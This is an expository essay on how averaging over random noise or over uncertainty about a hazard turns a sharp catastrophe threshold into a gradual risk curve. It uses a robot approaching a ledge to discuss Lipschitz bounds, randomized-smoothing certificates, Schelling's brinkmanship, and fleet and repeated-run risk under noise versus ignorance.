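# Smoothing sharp catastrophes by averaging over noise and uncertainty

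## What is a cliff in risk, and why smooth it?

In the study of risk, a cliff is a boundary where a tiny change in circumstances turns a safe outcome into a catastrophic one. For example, a robot driving toward a ledge is safe if it stops with its front wheels on the floor, but falls if they pass the edge. Although there is no outcome in between, engineers, safety analysts and military strategists often describe such situations with a probability of catastrophe that rises gradually as the edge gets closer. They get this gradual curve by averaging over either the randomness in how the robot moves or their own uncertainty about where the ledge is.

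Robots sometimes drive off edges. In July 2017, a K5 security robot was mapping the grounds of an office complex in Washington DC when it fell down some steps and into a fountain (Keating, 2017, *The 'suicidal robot' that drowned in a fountain didn't kill itself*). The K5 had a system for detecting drops, but its maker, Knightscope, said that the software meant to detect wheel slip missed a skid on loose bricks, which made the drop detection useless that day (Robitzski, *'Suicidal Robot' Investigation Finds There was 'No Foul Play'*).

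### The robot in numbers

Suppose a simpler robot drives in a straight line toward a ledge 100 cm from its starting point. Its state, x, is the distance in centimetres from the start to where its front wheels stop. In general, a state is any set of measurements of an agent's situation that determines the outcome. It need not be a physical position, but it must make sense to call two states near or far apart.

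A catastrophe is an irreparable harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use the word in this sense, which takes in a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle as well as disasters on the scale of a society. Size is not the criterion. What counts is that nothing done later can make up for the loss, and Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point to the self-driving car, for which no amount of good driving after a crash undoes the crash. By this standard the K5's fall was hardly a catastrophe for Knightscope, which had a replacement on site within 48 hours and set about rebuilding the original. The robot at the 100 cm ledge has no such luck: the fall destroys it. (The word has nothing to do here with the catastrophe theory of René Thom and Christopher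 Zeeman, a branch of mathematics about equilibria that vanish suddenly as conditions change smoothly, although Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, does apply that theory to AI risk.)

The catastrophe function is 0 (no catastrophe) when x is below 100 and 1 (catastrophe) when x is 100 or more. It describes a robot that stops exactly at its target, near a ledge whose location is known.

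Real robots skid, so they don't always stop exactly where they aim. Suppose a robot's stopping points are normally distributed around its target with a standard deviation of 2 cm, so that about two in three land within 2 cm of the target. This scatter is noise, meaning randomness in the world that varies independently from run to run, and its standard deviation is the noise width, s. A robot that aims for 96 cm has a safety margin m of 4 cm, or two standard deviations, and will overshoot the ledge in about 2.3% of runs. The catastrophe probability p(x) at x = 96 is therefore about 2.3%, where x now stands for the state the robot aims for.

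Ignorance can produce the same figure without any skidding. Suppose the robot has perfect brakes but a poor map, which places the ledge "at 100 cm, give or take 2 cm", and the sender's belief about its location follows the same normal curve. Someone who sends this robot to 96 cm should again put the chance of a fall at 2.3%. Nothing random happens during the run, and the percentage measures the sender's uncertainty about where the ledge already is. The K5 accident seems to have involved both randomness and ignorance, since a skid is a matter of chance, while the bricks were already loose and the robot's software had failed to register this.

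| Robot aims for | Outcome with perfect brakes and a perfect map | Catastrophe probability with s = 2 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cm | safe (0) | less than one in a million |
| 94 cm | safe (0) | 0.13% |
| 96 cm | safe (0) | 2.3% |
| 98 cm | safe (0) | 16% |
| 99.9 cm | safe (0) | 48% |
| 100 cm | catastrophe (1) | 50% |
| 102 cm | catastrophe (1) | 84% |

Moving the last millimetre to the ledge takes you from safety to ruin in the middle column, but changes the risk by two percentage points in the right-hand column.

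The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest rate at which it can change per unit of distance. For the skidding robot, L is about 0.2 per centimetre and depends only on s. Moving the target 1 cm further on raises the chance of a fall by at most 20 percentage points, wherever the robot is aiming. The 0/1 function has no Lipschitz constant, because its rate of change has no upper limit. It changes at a rate of 10 per centimetre between 99.9 cm and 100 cm, and 100 per centimetre between 99.99 cm and 100 cm, and the rate keeps growing as the starting point gets closer to the edge.

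### What is awkward about a sharp edge

A sharp edge in risk makes it hard to learn about safety from experience. If the robot stops at 99.9 cm and survives, the test shows that 99.9 cm is safe but not whether 100 cm is. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) designed an algorithm for a rover exploring unknown terrain in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. They point out that without prior knowledge of what makes a place safe, nobody can ensure that every state the rover visits is safe, for example if the safety measure is discontinuous. They therefore assume a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast safety can change with distance. The rover measures how safe its present location is, subtracts an allowance for measurement error and L times the distance to an unvisited place, and treats that place as safe if the remainder still clears a threshold.

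The same arithmetic applies to the robot's catastrophe probability. Suppose the robot's operators have established that p is at most 1% at a certain target, and they are willing to accept 5%. With L at 0.2 per centimetre, they can move the target 0.2 cm closer to the ledge without further evidence, because the risk cannot rise by more than 4 points over that distance. This is a small distance, but if the risk had a sharp edge, they could not move the target any closer without further evidence.

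In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) also assume that the unknown safety function is Lipschitz. Their robot may skid unpredictably, a possibility they say earlier safe-exploration methods mostly left out. In both papers, the quantity that must not cross the threshold changes gradually, so readings taken at a safe distance give some warning of what lies ahead. The steepness of a hillside would give this kind of warning, but the height of the floor near a ledge would not, because the floor is level right up to the edge.

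The other problem is the gradient, the local slope that an optimiser uses to decide which way to move. The 0/1 function has a gradient of zero at 10 cm, at 50 cm and at 99.9 cm, and no gradient at the edge itself. A planning program that adjusts the target by following slopes would therefore have no basis for choosing 50 cm over 99.9 cm. The same problem arises in robotics at a threshold that should be crossed, the moment a robot touches an object it is supposed to push. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) explains that as long as robot and object stay apart throughout a simulated run, small changes to the controls don't affect the object's motion, so the derivatives are zero and don't guide the optimiser towards contact. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026) notes in its survey of physics simulators that an average over random perturbations can be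 smooth even where the underlying function jumps. Smoothing can also give a flat region a slope that the optimiser can follow.

To find how the risk changes with the target, however, we have to average the outcomes before taking the slope. If we simulate a thousand skidding stops aimed at 96 cm and average the slopes of the 0/1 function at the stopping points, we get zero, because every slope is zero. If we average the outcomes first and then compare neighbouring targets, we find that the risk climbs by about 2.7 percentage points per centimetre. The contact-model tutorial describes this discrepancy as a bias, since averaging ordinary derivatives leaves out what the jumps contribute.

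It also warns that the smoothed problem can differ from the original even when its slope is correct. This matters a lot when an engineer has added the noise to give the optimiser a slope to follow. Suppose the planner assumes s = 0.5 cm but the real robot skids with s = 2 cm. At a target of 98 cm, the planner computes a risk of about 0.003%, while the true risk is 16%.

Three groups have reason to want risk to change gradually instead of jumping at a cliff. For designers of learning systems, a bound on how fast risk can change lets a machine infer the safety of a new situation from similar ones, and it can support guarantees that a learner will avoid catastrophe. Designers of planners want a gradient that points away from the cliff before the robot gets there. Analysts who must publish a risk figure want a number they can compare with a legal or engineering limit, which they don't have if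 the risk is either 0 or 1 depending on where the cliff is.

None of them can measure that probability directly. Plaut and colleagues point out that in the real world, we observe whether a catastrophe happened but never how probable it was. If one robot aims for 98 cm and another aims for 50 cm, and both stop safely, their records are the same, except perhaps for a near miss that somebody happened to notice.

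### Schelling's brink

The idea that a feared edge is really a slope is older than any of this work, and its best-known statement comes from nuclear strategy. The word "brinkmanship" began as an insult. Joshua Pollack, in Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017), traces it to a campaign speech of February 1956 in which Adlai Stevenson attacked the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles. Dulles had told *Life* magazine that the necessary art was to get to the verge of war without getting into the war. His description implies a sharp edge, which a statesman with steady nerves can walk up to while keeping full control of whether to take the last step.

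The economist Thomas Schelling rejected the picture. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) described the brink as "a curved slope that one can stand on with some risk of slipping". The slope gets steeper toward the chasm, and the risk grows with it. The robot's table has this shape on the near side of the ledge. Moving the target from 94 to 96 cm adds about 2 percentage points of risk, and moving it from 96 to 98 cm adds almost 14.

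In Schelling's account, the edge becomes a slope because nobody fully controls the events of a crisis. War could start through a false alarm, a mechanical failure, somebody's panic, or a misreading of what the other side intended. He also counted the workings of government among the sources of chance. A hurried decision may depend on who is in the room and which studies are finished, so even a government of cool-headed people cannot say in advance exactly what it will do.

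Schelling needed the slope to solve a problem about threats. A country that threatens to start an all-out nuclear war also threatens its own destruction, so its opponent has good reason not to believe it. If the edge is sharp, the country has nothing smaller to threaten. A slope lets it take a step that creates some chance of a war neither side wants, and leave the opponent to remove the danger by giving way. In Schelling's example of two people in a rowing boat, the threat "row, or I'll drown us both" is not credible, but starting to rock the boat is. He also imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day until the opponent complies, with odds known to both sides, and sets off total war if the wrong number comes up. The box is appealing because the size of the risk can be adjusted. If the threat fails, a one-in-twenty chance of war still leaves the threatener nineteen chances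 in twenty of escaping it, although a smaller chance also frightens the opponent less.

Schelling also saw that a safe outcome is weak evidence of a small risk. If one side provokes a crisis and no war follows, it has little more reason to think the risk was small than a survivor of one round of Russian roulette has to think the game is harmless. His slope was also irregular, so neither the person standing on it nor the onlookers could be sure how great the danger was or how much the next step would add. This is like the robot's operators knowing that it skids but not knowing s.

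Later strategists have disputed where the chance comes from. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Pauly and McDermott report Robert Powell's objection that if leaders keep control of escalation and behave rationally, limited moves stay limited and only accidents are left to chance. Pauly and McDermott answer that leaders do keep control, but their choices are unpredictable because fear, anger and the wish for revenge affect how they respond to accidents they did not cause. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 aircraft over Cuba without Moscow's permission, but the decision about how to respond was still President Kennedy's.

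The reply seems right as far as it goes, but Powell's objection shows that the slope exists only to the extent that something is really unpredictable or unknown. With perfectly controlled leaders, or with perfect brakes and a perfect map, the sharp edge returns. Even with s at 2 cm, a robot aimed at 96 cm has a 2.3% chance of falling, but each run still ends either on the floor or at the bottom of the drop. Does the smooth probability describe the ledge accurately, or does it hide the ledge from the people who rely on the number?

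## How does averaging turn a cliff into a slope, and how steep is the slope?

The percentages in the robot's table all come from one short formula. The robot falls if its skid carries it forward by the safety margin m or more. With a normally distributed skid, the chance of a fall therefore depends only on how many standard deviations fit into the margin:

p = Φ(−m/s)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below z. For the robot aimed at 96 cm, Φ(−2) gives the 2.3% in the table.

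Each centimetre that the target moves toward the ledge takes a centimetre off the margin, which is 1/s standard deviations. The risk therefore rises at a rate of φ(m/s)/s, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. That curve is highest in the middle, at 1/√(2π) or about 0.4, so the slope is steepest when the robot aims exactly for the ledge. This gives the Lipschitz constant:

L = 1/(s√(2π)) ≈ 0.4/s

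| Noise width s | Maximum slope L | Most that a 1 cm move can add to the risk | Distance over which the risk climbs from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.4 per metre | 0.4 percentage points | 4.7 m |
| 0.1 m | 4 per metre | 4 percentage points | 47 cm |
| 0.01 m | 40 per metre | 38 percentage points | 4.7 cm |

Cutting the noise to a tenth makes the slope ten times as steep and a tenth as long. As s approaches zero, L grows without limit and p approaches the original 0/1 function.

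Away from the ledge, less noise can mean a gentler slope. For a robot with a margin of 4 cm, the slope at its target is greatest when s is also 4 cm, at about 6 percentage points per centimetre. It falls to 2.7 points when s is 2 cm, and to about a hundredth of a point when s is 1 cm. With better brakes, the risk barely changes across most of the floor, and nearly all of the rise happens in a narrow strip at the edge.

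### Any catastrophe, in any number of dimensions

A straight ledge is a convenient example, but the argument works for a catastrophic region of any shape. Think of the region as a stain on the floor, and of the robot's possible stopping points as a cloud centred on its target. The catastrophe probability is the share of the cloud that lies over the stain. When the target moves, the cloud slides along and the stain stays where it is. The stain may have a sharp and ragged edge, but the cloud thins out gradually, so the share over the stain changes gradually too. (This assumes that the robot commits to a target before the skid happens.)

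Mathematicians call this kind of sliding average a convolution. Let f(t) be 1 if stopping at t is catastrophic and 0 if it is safe, and let q be the density of the noise. Then

p(x) = ∫ f(t) q(t − x) dt

The target x appears only inside q, so p takes its smoothness from the noise, however jagged f is. With normal noise, p has derivatives of every order. *A multivariate central limit theorem for Lipschitz and smooth test functions* (2018) proves this for the average of any bounded function over normal noise. (The function must also be "measurable", a technical condition that any region an engineer could describe will meet.) The paper also gives an upper bound on the size of the derivatives, which is multiplied by a factor proportional to 1/s with each further order.

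The most p can change between two targets is the total variation distance between their two clouds, which is the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions can give to the same event. As the robot's target moves, a stain raises the risk wherever the second cloud is denser than the first, and lowers it or makes no difference elsewhere. The worst possible stain therefore covers exactly the places where the second cloud is denser. *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean* (2018) defines the distance equivalently as half the total area between the two density curves. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) uses this limit for noise of any distribution.

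For two normal clouds of width s with centres r apart, the total variation distance is 2Φ(r/(2s)) − 1. This is at most r/(s√(2π)) and is close to that limit when r is small, as *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) also states for clouds of unit width. So the slope of 0.4/s found for the straight ledge is an upper limit for every catastrophic region, in any number of dimensions.

The second cloud is denser than the first at every point nearer to the second target than to the first. The worst stain is therefore a flat cliff, covering everything beyond a straight boundary that crosses the robot's path at right angles, halfway between the two targets. When s is 2 cm and the target moves from 99 cm to 101 cm, the risk of going over the ledge at 100 cm rises from 31% to 69%. No arrangement of potholes, trenches or winding edges could raise the risk by more than those 38 points over a 2 cm move.

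The limit on the slope doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but the total size of the disturbance does. If a state consists of 10,000 measurements, and each one varies independently with standard deviation s, the slope stays below 0.4/s, but the agent typically ends up about 100 × s away from the state it aimed for and almost never lands close to it.

### A constant that was twice too large

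Much of this mathematics comes from research on image classifiers, which also have cliffs, because a change too small for a person to notice can flip an image's label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, studied a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. They proved exactly how much an image can be changed with no risk of changing the majority label, without assuming anything about the classifier. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one of their smoothed classifiers labelled 49% of test images correctly and provably kept those labels under any change smaller than 0.5, where changing one pixel by its full range of 255 counts as 1.

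The theorem also applies to the robot if we replace "wrong label" with "catastrophe" and the added noise with the skid. In practice, though, a classifier's designer chooses the noise and can sample it thousands of times on the same image, while the robot's operators can't choose how it skids and get only one sample per run.

In the same year, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Li and colleagues, 2019) gave a short proof that the smoothed function is Lipschitz, with a constant of √(2/π)/s, or about 0.8/s, for noise of width s. This is twice the true maximum slope because the proof counts places ahead of the target and places behind it as if both could raise the risk. A catastrophic place behind lowers the slope, because the robot is moving away from it. The slope could reach 0.8/s only if the places behind had a catastrophe value of −1,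 but the function runs from 0 to 1.

*The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) halved the constant to 1/(s√(2π)), assuming that the function being averaged is itself Lipschitz, with a Lipschitz constant that can be arbitrarily large. A true cliff doesn't satisfy this assumption, but the argument from total variation gives the same constant without it. The larger constant has stayed in use, for example in the robustness rating for image classifiers in *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023). It doesn't lead to false guarantees, but using 0.8/s instead of 0.4/s would let the robot's operators move the target only half as far on the same evidence.

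### Measuring risk in standard deviations

Even the correct L is too conservative for a robot far from the edge, because it applies the steepest slope anywhere to every point on the floor. Salman and colleagues also proved a sharper result that takes the local slope into account. It uses the probit scale, which replaces a probability p with Φ⁻¹(p), the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a normal curve's cumulative probability is p. On this scale 2.3% becomes −2, 16% becomes −1 and 50% becomes 0, and the risk never changes faster than 1/s per unit of distance, for any catastrophic region. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that the constant depends only on the noise and that the original function need only be measurable.

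The proof works by finding the catastrophic region that makes the risk climb fastest when the present risk is p. For normal noise, the slope of p in some direction is 1/s times an average over all outcomes, in which a catastrophic outcome counts by how many standard deviations forward the noise has carried the robot and a safe outcome counts as zero. Exchanging a piece of the region for an equally probable piece further forward therefore raises the slope without changing the risk at the present target. Such exchanges are possible until the region consists of everything beyond a flat boundary, so a flat cliff is again the worst case. Its slope is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/s. The probit scale stretches a small change in p by a factor of 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the slope on that scale is 1/s.

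It follows that moving a distance r can add at most r/s to the risk on the probit scale. Translated back into probabilities, this is the shift formula:

new risk ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/s)

Cohen and colleagues had derived the equivalent formula for a classifier's chance of giving the right label. They also showed that no stronger guarantee is possible without knowing more about the classifier, because the inequality becomes an equality when the classifier's decision boundary is flat.

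In the earlier example, the operators start from a risk of at most 1% and will accept 5%, with s at 2 cm. On the probit scale, 1% is −2.33 and 5% is −1.64, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations. They can therefore move the target 0.68 × 2 cm, or almost 1.4 cm, closer to the ledge, instead of the 0.2 cm that L alone allows. The next table compares the guarantees for other distances, starting from a risk of 1%.

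| Distance moved | Risk at most, with the older constant 0.8/s | Risk at most, with L = 0.4/s | Risk at most, with the shift formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 21% | 11% | 1.9% |
| 1 cm | 41% | 21% | 3.4% |
| 2 cm | 81% | 41% | 9.2% |
| 4 cm | 100% | 81% | 37% |

The percentages in the last column are also the true risks if the hazard is a flat ledge straight ahead, so you could improve on them only by knowing the hazard's shape.

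The shift formula still allows a very small risk to grow by a large factor over a short distance. A move of one standard deviation can raise a risk of one in a million to about 87 in a million. The absolute change is tiny, but it would breach a regulatory limit of ten in a million. The formula also limits how fast a retreat can reduce the risk. A robot at 50% risk has to back away by at least 4.75 standard deviations to reach one in a million, whatever the shape of the hazard.

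Noise often differs from one direction to another. A robot's skid may have a standard deviation of 2 cm along its path but only 0.5 cm to the side. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) extends the probit result to this case by measuring each move in standard deviations of the noise in that direction. A 1 cm move forward is then half a standard deviation, and a 1 cm move sideways is two. From a starting risk of 1%, the forward move can raise the risk to 3.4% and the sideways move to 37%.

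### When the location of the ledge is unknown

Uncertainty about where the ledge lies produces the same curve as the skid. For the robot with perfect brakes and a poor map, let F(x) be the probability the sender assigns to the ledge lying at x or nearer. A robot that stops at x has fallen if the ledge lies at x or nearer, so p(x) = F(x). The slope at x is therefore the density of the sender's belief at x, and L is the peak of that density. If the belief is normal with standard deviation s, L is about 0.4/s, as it was for the skid.

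Beliefs need not be normally distributed, and their standard deviation alone doesn't determine L. All four beliefs in the next table have a standard deviation of 2 cm.

| Belief about the ledge's location | Maximum slope L |
|---|---|
| Uniform: equally likely anywhere in a range of about 7 cm | 0.14 per cm |
| Normal | 0.20 per cm |
| Double exponential: sharply peaked, with long tails | 0.35 per cm |
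| Even chances of a tight normal curve (standard deviation 1 mm) and a wide one (2.8 cm) with the same centre | 2.1 per cm |

The uniform case has an equivalent for noise. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) proves that noise spread evenly over an interval gives an L of one divided by the interval's width, and that no smaller constant would hold for every function. Among all beliefs with a given standard deviation s, the uniform one has the lowest peak, at about 0.29/s, so L must grow as s shrinks, whatever the belief's shape. But a given s sets no upper limit on L. In the table's last row, the sender thinks it quite possible that the ledge is within a millimetre or so of one particular spot. Moving the target one millimetre there can add about 20 percentage points to the risk, even though the standard deviation is the same as in the other rows.

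Most real robots have both poor brakes and a poor map. If the skid and the error in the map are independent and both normal, what matters is the difference between the robot's stopping point and the ledge's true position. That difference is also normal, and its standard deviation is the root of the sum of the squares:

s = √(s_noise² + s_ignorance²)

With 2 cm of each, s is 2.8 cm. The maximum slope falls from 0.20 to 0.14 per centimetre, but the risk at 96 cm rises from 2.3% to 7.9%. The extra uncertainty spreads some of the risk onto floor that used to be almost free of it, so a gentler slope does not mean the robot is safer.

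The larger source of uncertainty mostly determines s. If the sender is unsure of the ledge's position by 10 cm, halving the skid from 2 cm to 1 cm reduces s only from 10.2 to 10.05 cm, so spending money on a survey would help more than spending it on better brakes.

The formula also holds only if the two errors are independent. Suppose the robot made its map with the same badly calibrated wheel sensor that it now uses to decide when to stop. If the sensor places the ledge 3 cm too far away, it may also make the robot stop about 3 cm late or early, so the errors partly cancel or add up. If they cancel completely, s is zero and the sharp edge returns, even though the sender is still quite unsure where the ledge is.

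### Where smoothing fails

The sliding-cloud argument works only if the cloud has no probability concentrated at single points, spreads in the right direction and keeps its shape as it moves. Each of these conditions can fail in practice.

Suppose the robot's brake catches on a toothed wheel, so that the robot overshoots by 0, 2 or 4 cm, with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. Its catastrophe probability p is zero for any target short of 96 cm, then jumps to 25% at 96 cm, 50% at 98 cm and 100% at 100 cm. The noise has split one cliff into three smaller ones, so p still has no Lipschitz constant. The standard deviation of the overshoot is about 1.7 cm, for which the formula for normal noise would wrongly give a maximum slope of 0.24 per centimetre. If the target moves by a millimetre, none of the new possible stopping points matches an old one. The total variation distance between the two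 distributions is therefore 1, the maximum, and a hazard made of narrow slots in the floor could take the risk from 0 to 100% in that millimetre. Finer teeth help with a single ledge, because each step in p is then lower. The random numbers in a computer simulation are also discrete, but their steps are normally far too small to matter.

If a belief gives a single value a positive probability, the catastrophe probability jumps by that amount at that value. For example, if the building plans show the ledge at exactly 100 cm, the sender might give a 50% chance to the plans being exactly right and spread the other 50% over nearby positions. The catastrophe probability then rises smoothly up to 100 cm, jumps by 50 percentage points and rises smoothly again. This is the limiting case of the last row in the table of beliefs, with the tight curve shrunk to a point. People often hold beliefs of this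 kind because they get many of their numbers from drawings, data sheets and legal limits.

Only the part of the noise at right angles to the cliff smooths it. If a robot skids only parallel to a straight ledge, the skid never brings it closer to the ledge, so its catastrophe probability is still 0 or 1. If the ledge crosses the robot's path at 45 degrees, a sideways skid of width s smooths the cliff as much as a skid of width 0.7s at right angles to the ledge. The result of Eiras and colleagues therefore requires some noise in every direction. As the noise in one direction shrinks to nothing, a given move in that direction spans more and more standard deviations, until the guarantee is empty. In a state with a thousand measurements, 999 can be noisy while the cliff stays perfectly sharp in the last one. Likewise, a sender who knows where the ledge is still faces a jump from 0 to 1, even with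 no idea how long the ledge is or how deep the drop is.

The last failure is the hardest to spot, because the noise can be normally distributed at every target. The slope formulas assume that s is the same everywhere. Suppose the ledge is still at 100 cm, but the floor is dry up to 95 cm, with a skid of 1 cm, and wet beyond it, with a skid of 3 cm for any robot that aims past that line. A robot aiming just short of 95 cm has a margin of five standard deviations and a risk of about 3 in 10 million. If it aims just past 95 cm, the same 5 cm margin is only 1.7 standard deviations and the risk jumps to 4.8%, which creates a new cliff at the edge of the wet floor, 5 cm before the real one.

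If the skid widens gradually, there is no jump, but the slope is still steeper than the simple formula allows. For a straight ledge, the slope is (φ(m/s)/s) × (1 + (m/s)s′), where s′ is the growth in s for each centimetre the target moves forward. At a margin of two standard deviations, a skid that grows by half a centimetre per centimetre doubles the slope. *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians* (2025) quotes Devroye and colleagues' general bound on the total variation distance between two one-dimensional normal curves. If one curve has a width of 1, the bound is half the distance between their centres plus one and a half times the difference between their variances. The second term remains even if the centres coincide, so a change in the noise can change the risk even if the target doesn't move.

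In states with many measurements, this effect is severe. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the worst catastrophic region for two states with different noise widths. The region is now the inside or outside of a ball, rather than everything beyond a flat boundary. For a state with 3,072 measurements, the number in a small colour image from the CIFAR-10 collection, and a catastrophe probability of 0.1%, they calculated that narrowing the noise by 5% could push the risk above 50%. For large photographs with 196,608 measurements, a reduction of less than 1% would be enough.

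Less noise can be much more dangerous here because the outcomes form a thin shell around the target. With 3,072 independent disturbances, the total displacement is almost always close to 55s and varies by only about 0.7s between trials, so a catastrophic ball just inside the shell is almost never hit. Noise that is 5% narrower forms a shell about 2.8s closer in, which lies mostly inside the ball. Few real hazards are likely to have this shape, but a guarantee meant to cover every possible hazard has to cover this one too.

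One remedy is to require a constant noise width only near the state in question. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the guarantee for a smoothed classifier still holds under this condition, as far as the usual formula allows or as far as the noise width stays constant, whichever is less. Outside that region, the noise may vary in any way. This freedom is useful because narrow noise works best against small changes to an image and wide noise against large ones. In the paper's system, one smoothed model picks the noise width for each image and certifies how far that choice stays the same, and a second model then classifies the image with that noise. Each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and the chance that either is wrong is at most the sum of the two.

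For the robot with a target at 92 cm, on dry floor, the shift formula is valid for any move of less than 3 cm. For larger moves, the operators need to know how slippery the floor is beyond 95 cm, which they can't learn from any number of runs on the dry part.

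## Does it matter whether the smoothness comes from noise or from ignorance?

A robot with poor brakes and a robot with a poor map can have the same probability of catastrophe at every target. Operators planning a single run can use that probability without knowing whether it comes from the brakes or the map. They need to know if they plan more runs, with the same robot or another, because the skid varies from run to run while the ledge stays in the same place.

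### A thousand robots at the same ledge

Suppose 1,000 identical robots aim for the same target, each with a 0.1% risk of falling. If the risk comes from independent skids, the operators will lose one robot on average. The chance that all 1,000 survive is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and the operators will almost never lose more than five.

If the robots instead have perfect brakes and share one map, with a 0.1% chance that the ledge is at or before the target, there is a 99.9% chance that none fall and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected loss is still one robot. An insurer who looked only at expected losses would charge both fleets the same premium, but would need reserves to replace 1,000 robots in the second case and only a handful in the first.

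When the robots share a ledge, the operators can also send one robot ahead and keep the others at home if it falls. If it stops safely, the other 999 are safe at the same target. This cuts the expected loss from one robot to a thousandth of a robot. A scout doesn't help when the robots skid independently, at least if the operators already know how much their robots skid, because each of the others still faces a 0.1% risk after the scout comes back.

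Some uncertainties fall between these two. Rain varies randomly from day to day, but it wets the floor for every robot that runs that day. A fault in a robot's distance sensor is fixed but unknown to the operators, and it differs from robot to robot. The next table assumes that each source alone gives a 0.1% risk per run, and that the single robot makes its runs on different days.

| Source of the risk | 1,000 robots, one run each on the same day | One robot, up to 1,000 runs |
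|---|---|---|
| Independent skids | 63% chance of at least one fall | 63% chance that it falls |
| Rain on the day | 0.1% chance that all fall | 63% chance that it falls |
| A fixed sensor fault, different in each robot | 63% chance of at least one fall | 0.1% chance that it falls |
| Unknown position of the ledge | 0.1% chance that all fall | 0.1% chance that it falls |

Both randomness and ignorance can destroy a whole fleet at once or cause separate losses over time. Which happens depends on whether the runs share the uncertain factor. The unknown ledge is the extreme case because every robot faces the same ledge on every run.

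Most fleets face a mixture of noise and ignorance. The robot with a 2 cm skid and a 2 cm error in its map had a 7.9% risk of falling at a target of 96 cm. If two such robots use the same map and the first one falls, the risk for the second rises to 29%, because the fall makes it more likely that the ledge is nearer than the map shows. If the first survives, the risk for the second drops to 6.0%. The chance of losing both robots is 2.3%, but an analyst who treated the two runs as independent would calculate 0.6%.

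Engineers have long known about this mistake. They call noise aleatory uncertainty and ignorance epistemic uncertainty. In *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that analysts may miss this dependence if they model the uncertainty as the wrong kind. Their two simple examples, one about systems and one about reliability over time, are engineering counterparts of the fleet and the repeated run.

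### The price of standing still

Suppose a robot has perfect brakes but a map so poor that the ledge is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 cm. On a first run, the probability of catastrophe rises by one percentage point per centimetre. Once the robot has reached 50 cm safely, the ledge must lie in the remaining 50 cm. Moving on to 60 cm crosses a fifth of that stretch, so it carries a 20% risk. Staying at 50 cm, or going back to 30 cm and returning, carries no risk.

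In general, if F(x) is again the probability that the ledge lies at x or nearer, a robot that has safely reached a and moves on to b faces a risk of

(F(b) − F(a)) / (1 − F(a))

A robot that has an accurate map but skids runs a 20% risk of falling on every visit to 60 cm. Over ten visits, its chance of falling is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The robot with the poor map faces the 20% risk only once. If it doesn't fall on the first visit, it can return to 60 cm safely any number of times.

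Caution also affects the two robots' risks differently. If the skidding robot has to keep working near the ledge, aiming shorter reduces its risk on every later run. The robot with the poor map doesn't reduce its risk by retreating from a place it has already reached, or by moving forward in smaller steps. Ten steps of 1 cm from 50 to 60 cm have a combined risk of exactly 20%, the same as one 10 cm move, because the robot crosses the same stretch of unexplored floor either way. The skidding robot, however, could slip at each of the ten stops.

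Ignorance therefore smooths the cliff only for a robot that has not yet explored. After the robot has reached 50 cm, its risk is zero for any target up to 50 cm and climbs by two percentage points per centimetre beyond it. The curve has no jump, but it has a corner exactly where the robot stands. (An agent that learns in this way may also want to change its safety margin as it goes.)

Survival is informative here only because the operators know which kind of robot they have. If they don't, ten safe visits to 60 cm could mean that the floor is solid there or that the robot has been lucky. Toxicologists face a similar problem when half of a group of animals survives a dose, since the survivors may have been lucky or may tolerate higher doses.

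### Two traditions in the economics of catastrophes

Economists who study climate change, fisheries and epidemics have built models of both kinds. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) call them the hazard-rate approach and the unknown-threshold approach. A hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in the next short period, given that none has happened yet.

In the hazard-rate approach, this chance depends only on the current state, such as today's temperature. The probability of surviving until time t is

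exp(−∫ h(x) dt)

where h(x) is the hazard rate at the state occupied at each moment. If the hazard rate at the present temperature is 1% a year, holding the temperature steady for a century gives a 37% chance of getting through it. Past temperatures have no influence, and a long quiet period teaches the planner nothing. An example is the model that de Zeeuw and van der Ploeg describe in *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth*, in which global warming affects when a damaging shock to productivity is likely to arrive. Their best response is to save extra capital for the shock and to tax carbon in proportion to the marginal hazard of a catastrophe.

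In the unknown-threshold approach, catastrophe happens as soon as the state passes a fixed but unknown point. The probability of survival is 1 − F(M), where F is the cumulative distribution of the threshold and M is the highest level reached so far. If the temperature stays steady for a century, M doesn't rise, so a world that has survived until then has a 100% chance of surviving that century. Liski and Salanié trace the formal approach to a 1976 problem by Murray Kemp about how to eat a cake of unknown size.

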